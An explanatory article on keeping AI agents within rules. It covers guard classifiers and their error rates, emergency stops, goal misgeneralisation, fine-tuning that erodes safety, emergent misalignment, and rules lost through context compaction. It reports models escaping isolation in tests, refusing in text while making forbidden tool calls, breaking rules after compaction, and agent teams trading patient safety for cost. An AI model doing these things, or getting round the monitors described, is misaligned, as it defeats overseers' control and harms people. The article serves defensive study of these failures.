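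For the rest, developers need a classifier, and classifiers vary widely in quality depending on their design. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi et al., 2026) compared four guards on 652 conversations, half of them harmful.

| Guard | Harmful conversations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of keywords | 32% | 95% |
| LlamaGuard | 50% | 98% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 93% | 82% |
| Lattice (the new method) | 93% | 90% |

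The keyword list is as predictable as a refund limit, but it misses two thirds of the harm because people can be cruel without using any word on the list. NeMo catches far more but raises more false alarms, which would be a bigger problem in a shop where few conversations are harmful. At the same error rates, if 100 conversations in 10,000 were harmful, NeMo would catch about 93 of them and also flag about 2,000 harmless ones.

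### Guards that accept new rules

Most such guards use a fixed definition of harm, but businesses have their own rules and change them. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained guards that receive the rules in plain language along with a record of what the agent did. The guard writes a short explanation and lists the rules the agent broke.

To teach the guards to use the rules they receive, the researchers included pairs of examples that differed in only one respect. In some pairs, only the rules changed, so sending a document might be allowed in one example and forbidden in the other. In other pairs, only the agent's behaviour changed. The wording of a rule can determine whether an agent has broken it. An agent that tries to delete a file and fails has broken a ban on attempting deletions but not a ban on completing them.

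The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard classified 89.3% of cases correctly on its developers' own test, but 71.8% on DynaBench, a test from another group. An older guard from that group, DynaGuard-8B, scored 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on AdaGuard's test. Each guard did better on the test its own developers had made, so a business with unusual rules is likely to see accuracy closer to the lower figures.

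AdaGuard also had higher error rates on DynaBench than on its own test. It wrongly flagged about 29% of the cases that complied with the rules, compared with about 4% on its own test, and missed 27% of violations, compared with 17%. An automatic block with the DynaBench error rates would stop a lot of legitimate work, and Feng and colleagues recommend that people still review decisions with serious consequences.

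Changing the refund limit from $100 to $150 in the rule engine takes a programmer, or at least somebody who can edit a setting. In AdaGuard it takes only a new sentence, and AdaGuard can also accept rules that nobody knows how to program. But where both would work, the engine is the better choice because it doesn't have to interpret the number.

### Treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He compares models to employees with access to important systems. Both can cause harm without being malicious, either by making mistakes or because an attacker takes control of them. Companies already limit what these employees can access and log what they do, and Nadella wants them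 to do the same for models, using controls outside the model.

On this view, a developer's assurances about training don't remove the customer's responsibility. A company can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way an engineer can trace a software fault to a line of code. Nadella's principles also include tamper-proof records, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and a rule that no model should check its own work. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

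The comparison with employees is sensible, but an employee can also do damage without exceeding their permissions, as the agent did when it changed the wrong record. Such controls are therefore limited, and a company that gives a model enough access to be useful still depends partly on how the model behaves.

AI developers use similar controls on their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and a monitor automatically stops the job if a model reaches the internet anyway. For staff use, OpenAI runs alignment tests and monitors the models closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse. OpenAI has reason to use several layers, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges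 that models in internal tests have got past controls meant to isolate them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an emergency stop, a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself fails, which is a sound design because the models don't keep running unsupervised.

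The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop, though, and somebody or something has to notice the problem first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 requiring staff to halt a flagged process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour. An emergency stop can therefore limit how long a violation continues, but preventing the first forbidden call requires a check before the call runs.

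## Whether trained and enforced rules survive a change of conditions

When conditions change, a trained-in rule fails if the policy learned something that worked only in the training situations, and an enforced rule fails if its model, sensors or list of forbidden actions no longer matches the world.

Suppose every lawn in the delivery robot's training had a hedge round it. The robot may have learned to avoid hedges rather than lawns, in which case it will cross the first lawn it meets without a hedge. A shield with a map of the lawns would stop it there, but would let it drive over any lawn newer than the map.

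### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of the first failure. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles and earns points only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

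The CoinRun agent is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. If its capabilities had failed, it would have died or got stuck. The reward was correct, but running to the right earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal.

Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right picks up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

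Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

A few open lawns in training might also be enough for the delivery robot, but its designers would first have to realise that hedges were a problem. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests how easily they could miss such a problem. An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and its training never required it to distinguish colour from shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

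### Constrained agents with new patients and changed physics

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents trained under constraints stay safe when their environment responds differently. They used eight algorithms, including CPO and PPO with a multiplier, to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others who absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The policies could not observe these differences directly.

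Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the healthy range 83–89% of the time. For new patients, this fell to 74–78%, a drop of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. All seven met the researchers' safety targets only on the training patient. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range just 37% of the time for the training patient and 39% for new patients.

Training on a single patient makes this failure likely, as does training with a coin that is always in the same place. More varied training might have reduced the loss, but the study didn't test that.

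In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods designed to cope with change, for example by varying the physics or disturbing the agent's observations during training. They compared these robust methods with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions. At the mildest of four levels of change, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score. At the most severe level, both groups scored lower and the robust methods' lead fell to 5.1 points.

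Methods often did not do best on the kind of change they were designed for. When several things changed at once, two of the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores. These results support the warning by Wibowo and colleagues that robustness to one change is not evidence of robustness to another.

An agent can perform well under changed conditions and still break its rules. In a test where a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, two methods both achieved 99.6% performance. One had trained with varied physics but no safety limit, and it exceeded the allowance for joint strain in every episode. The other also penalised actions whose safety was uncertain, and it stayed within the allowance in 84% of episodes.

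Some trained-in rules survive small changes. For example, random disturbances hardly affected the robot that Yang and colleagues had trained with both a filter and a penalty.

### Further training can undo a rule

A language model's policy may itself change after the developer has finished, because customers often *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safety, though by less.

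Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. This misalignment didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues used to limit the spread of misconduct from reward hacking, relies on the same effect.

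Training a model more thoroughly on its rules has given only limited protection. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, harmful rewards eventually overcame the constitutions. A few contrary examples led the model trained by Baines and colleagues to stop following a charter that its answers in conversation still supported. Developers who fine-tune a model therefore need to repeat the safety tests afterwards, and to test the model's actions as well as its answers about its rules.

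Fine-tuning has no effect on a limit outside the model, such as a payment system's cap on refunds.

### The same model in a chat and with tools

Giving a model tools can also change its behaviour, even if its weights stay the same. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

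The researchers traced much of this to how the prompt described the tools. They measured how well the model's internal state distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the prompt contained | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Request only, as in a chat | 0.927 |
| Plus an agent role and instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
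| Plus tool descriptions in the usual structured format | 0.740 |
| Same descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Structured format with meaningless words | 0.776 |

Plain text restored most of the separation even though the tools were the same. The structured format reduced the separation even when its words were meaningless. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn during tool training to associate this format with taking action.

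The proposed remedy is to have a model first judge the request with the tools described in plain text, and to pass it to the agent in the usual format only if it seems safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. It needs no retraining, but nearly three in ten harmful requests were still not refused.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat, and gave it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the refused requests led to an unsafe tool call. The matching requests named particular tools, so the wording changed as well as the setting.

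Command R had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate of unsafe calls after a refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

A model can refuse a request in writing and carry it out in the same turn, so someone who read only the replies would conclude that the rule had held. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that seven models let through came with a written refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which a model refused in text but still made a forbidden call, even when the prompt included safety instructions.

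Training a model to refuse in plain text sometimes carries over to its actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, training three models this way reduced the share of harmful calls they let through by 20 to 62 percentage points. But the training didn't transfer cleanly to every model, so developers can't rely on it. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their model still misbehaved in agentic tasks after chat-style safety training.

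### Rules that fade during a long task

An agent may also follow a rule at the start of a task and break it later. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models work through a simulated software fault. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points.

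Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. An operator who monitored only the incident number would have thought the agent was following all its instructions.

These figures come from runs in which Gamage also loaded descriptions of 20 extra tools, adding about 10,000 tokens. The amount of text predicted failures, while the number of turns made almost no difference. One model, Gemma 4 31B, rarely broke a rule. Violations of formatting rules are easy to count, but nobody has yet tested whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

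In Gamage's experiment, the rules stayed in the model's context, the text it can read while it works. In longer tasks, the rules may disappear because the agent's software usually replaces earlier text with a summary when the context is nearly full, a step called *compaction*.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was still in its context. After the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. They never broke a rule that the summary preserved, but they did so in 38% of cases where the summary didn't preserve it.

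Rules that models had learned in training survived compaction much better than rules stated only in their context. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules that a model couldn't have known beforehand. It raised them by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, because models often refuse such requests even when no rule in their context forbids them.

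When compaction removes rules, developers can easily put them back. Doing so after every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. Rules in the system message, which the software did not compact, showed no decay.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses in realistic programming tasks with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of three rules against cheating, an average of about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. A missing rule is not itself a violation, but Chen's results suggest that it makes violations more likely.

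More frequent compaction hardly affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so those scores would not have revealed the loss of the rules. The agents could recover most other information by rereading their own files, but those files did not contain the rules. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

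### Agents in teams

Putting an agent on a team is another change of conditions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed.

The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The test therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

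With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

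In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer kept to its assigned part, so the team was less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Controlling statistically for those three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. They explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

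The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team in the sepsis task.

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 |

The gain from group chat could be due to chance. The safety lead could fix problems in any file, whoever had written it. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts. It hardly changed how often they tested the program, and by itself it helped some models much more than others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

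The study covered only Claude models, but its main result is plausible because a programmer told to write one module has some reason to leave the rest alone. The safety lead worked by making someone responsible for the whole program.

### What a shield's model has to contain

An enforced rule doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, but a shield depends on its model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves how accurate that model has to be. If the rule is only to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can occur. It can also include transitions that never occur, and its probabilities don't have to be accurate.

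Suppose the delivery robot is on a path beside a lawn, and being on the grass is the only bad state. The robot can drive fast, drive slowly or stop.

| Action on the path | Next state in the shield's model | Next state in summer | Next state in frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Path or grass | Path or grass | Path or grass |
| Drive slowly | Path | Path | Path or grass |
| Stop | Path | Path | Path |

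The shield blocks driving fast and allows the other two actions. In summer this keeps the robot off the grass whether a fast robot would skid 1% of the time or 60%. If new tyres prevented all skidding, the shield would be stricter than necessary but still safe.

In frost, a robot that drives slowly can also slide onto the grass. The model lacks that transition, so the shield allows the move and its guarantee no longer holds. Even if the chance of sliding is 1% per step, a robot that takes 100 such steps has a 63% chance of sliding at least once.

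The designers could add the missing transition, but the shield would then allow the robot only to stop, so it would stay off the grass but never deliver a parcel.

A rule that also requires the agent to reach a goal needs a more accurate model. The model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, although their probabilities still don't matter. Suppose that in the model, a gate on the robot's route may open whenever the robot waits beside it, but the owner has locked the gate for good. The shield will let the robot enter a dead end in front of the gate and get stranded there, because in the model it can still get through eventually. The imaginary transition would do no harm if the robot only had to avoid the grass.

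Both theorems allow errors in how actions change the state, but not in what the sensors report. The shield uses observations to work out which states the robot might be in. If snow makes a lawn look like a road, the shield may rule out the robot's true position, even if its list of transitions is complete.

### Bad forecasts, bad thresholds and unfamiliar rules

Kwon and colleagues tried two kinds of enforcement on their diabetes policies, with very different results. One, a predictive shield, forecast how a patient's glucose would respond to the policy's most likely recommendations and made the dangerous ones less likely. It adjusted its forecasts to each patient's data, while the policy stayed fixed.

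The shield recovered much of the lost safety. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised time in the healthy range from 81.5% to 95.1% with CPO, and from 78.8% to 93.0% with PPO with a multiplier. It helped PCPO much less, because PCPO's policies were so poor that few of their choices were good even after adjustment.

The other kind of enforcement used fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin, and often left patients worse off than they were with no shield. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again. Thresholds that each look sensible can together produce dangerous swings when a patient's body responds with a delay.

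The predictive shield's guarantee depends on its forecasts. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is dangerously low, so the shield acts on any forecast below 80, which leaves a margin of 10. If the forecasts are no more than 10 too high in at least 95% of cases, each permitted action has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above. But the shield would allow a dose if the forecast were 82, even if glucose then fell to 69. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts. The shield also stops checking forecasts when glucose is already between 60 and 80, because it tended to overreact to small errors in that range.

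Physical robots have the same problem. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested prevented every violation in simulation but not on the real humanoid, probably because its model used the wrong mass for the robot.

Many guards are trained models, so although they enforce the rule from outside the policy, their judgement can misgeneralise just as the policy's can. AdaGuard and DynaGuard-8B, for example, each lost at least 16 percentage points of accuracy on the test made by the other's developers. The input format can matter too. Pan and colleagues found that their safety check worked much better when tools were described in plain text than in the structured format.

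### Noticing and repairing a failure

The least visible failures are those in which the agent keeps doing its job well.

| Failure | What an operator is likely to see | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learned the wrong goal | Competent work that breaks the rule | Train on more varied situations and test again |
| Fine-tuning weakened the rule | Good results on the new task | Retrain, then repeat the safety tests |
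| Compaction removed the rule | Normal task scores | Put the rule back after each compaction |
| Shield's model lacks a transition | Violations that the shield didn't try to block | Add the transition and recompute the shield |
| Shield or filter is too strict | Many interventions and unfinished tasks | Correct the model or thresholds |
| Guard misjudges unfamiliar cases | Blocked work that was legitimate, or violations that surface later | Add examples, and have people review serious cases |

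An enforcement mechanism that is too strict soon attracts complaints because parcels stop arriving, but one that misses violations can go unnoticed for as long as a misgeneralised policy. The shield logs only the actions it blocks, so if a robot makes permitted moves and slides across a frosty lawn, the log doesn't record it. The operator needs a separate record of what happened, such as footage from a camera on the lawn.

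Once someone finds the fault, an enforced rule is usually quicker to repair than a trained one. The designers can add a new lawn to the map in minutes, and recomputing a small shield takes seconds. To repair a trained rule, they have to work out what the policy learned instead, collect situations that distinguish it from the intended rule, retrain, and check that the new training hasn't damaged something else. But until the policy has trained with the change, a repaired shield causes the same problems as adding a rule late.

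Using both trained and enforced rules helps most when they don't depend on the same information. If the robot's policy and its filter both use one camera to recognise grass, snow can make both fail. A filter that uses a map and satellite positioning would still stop the robot at a snow-covered lawn, and a policy that recognises grass could still avoid a new lawn that is missing from the map.
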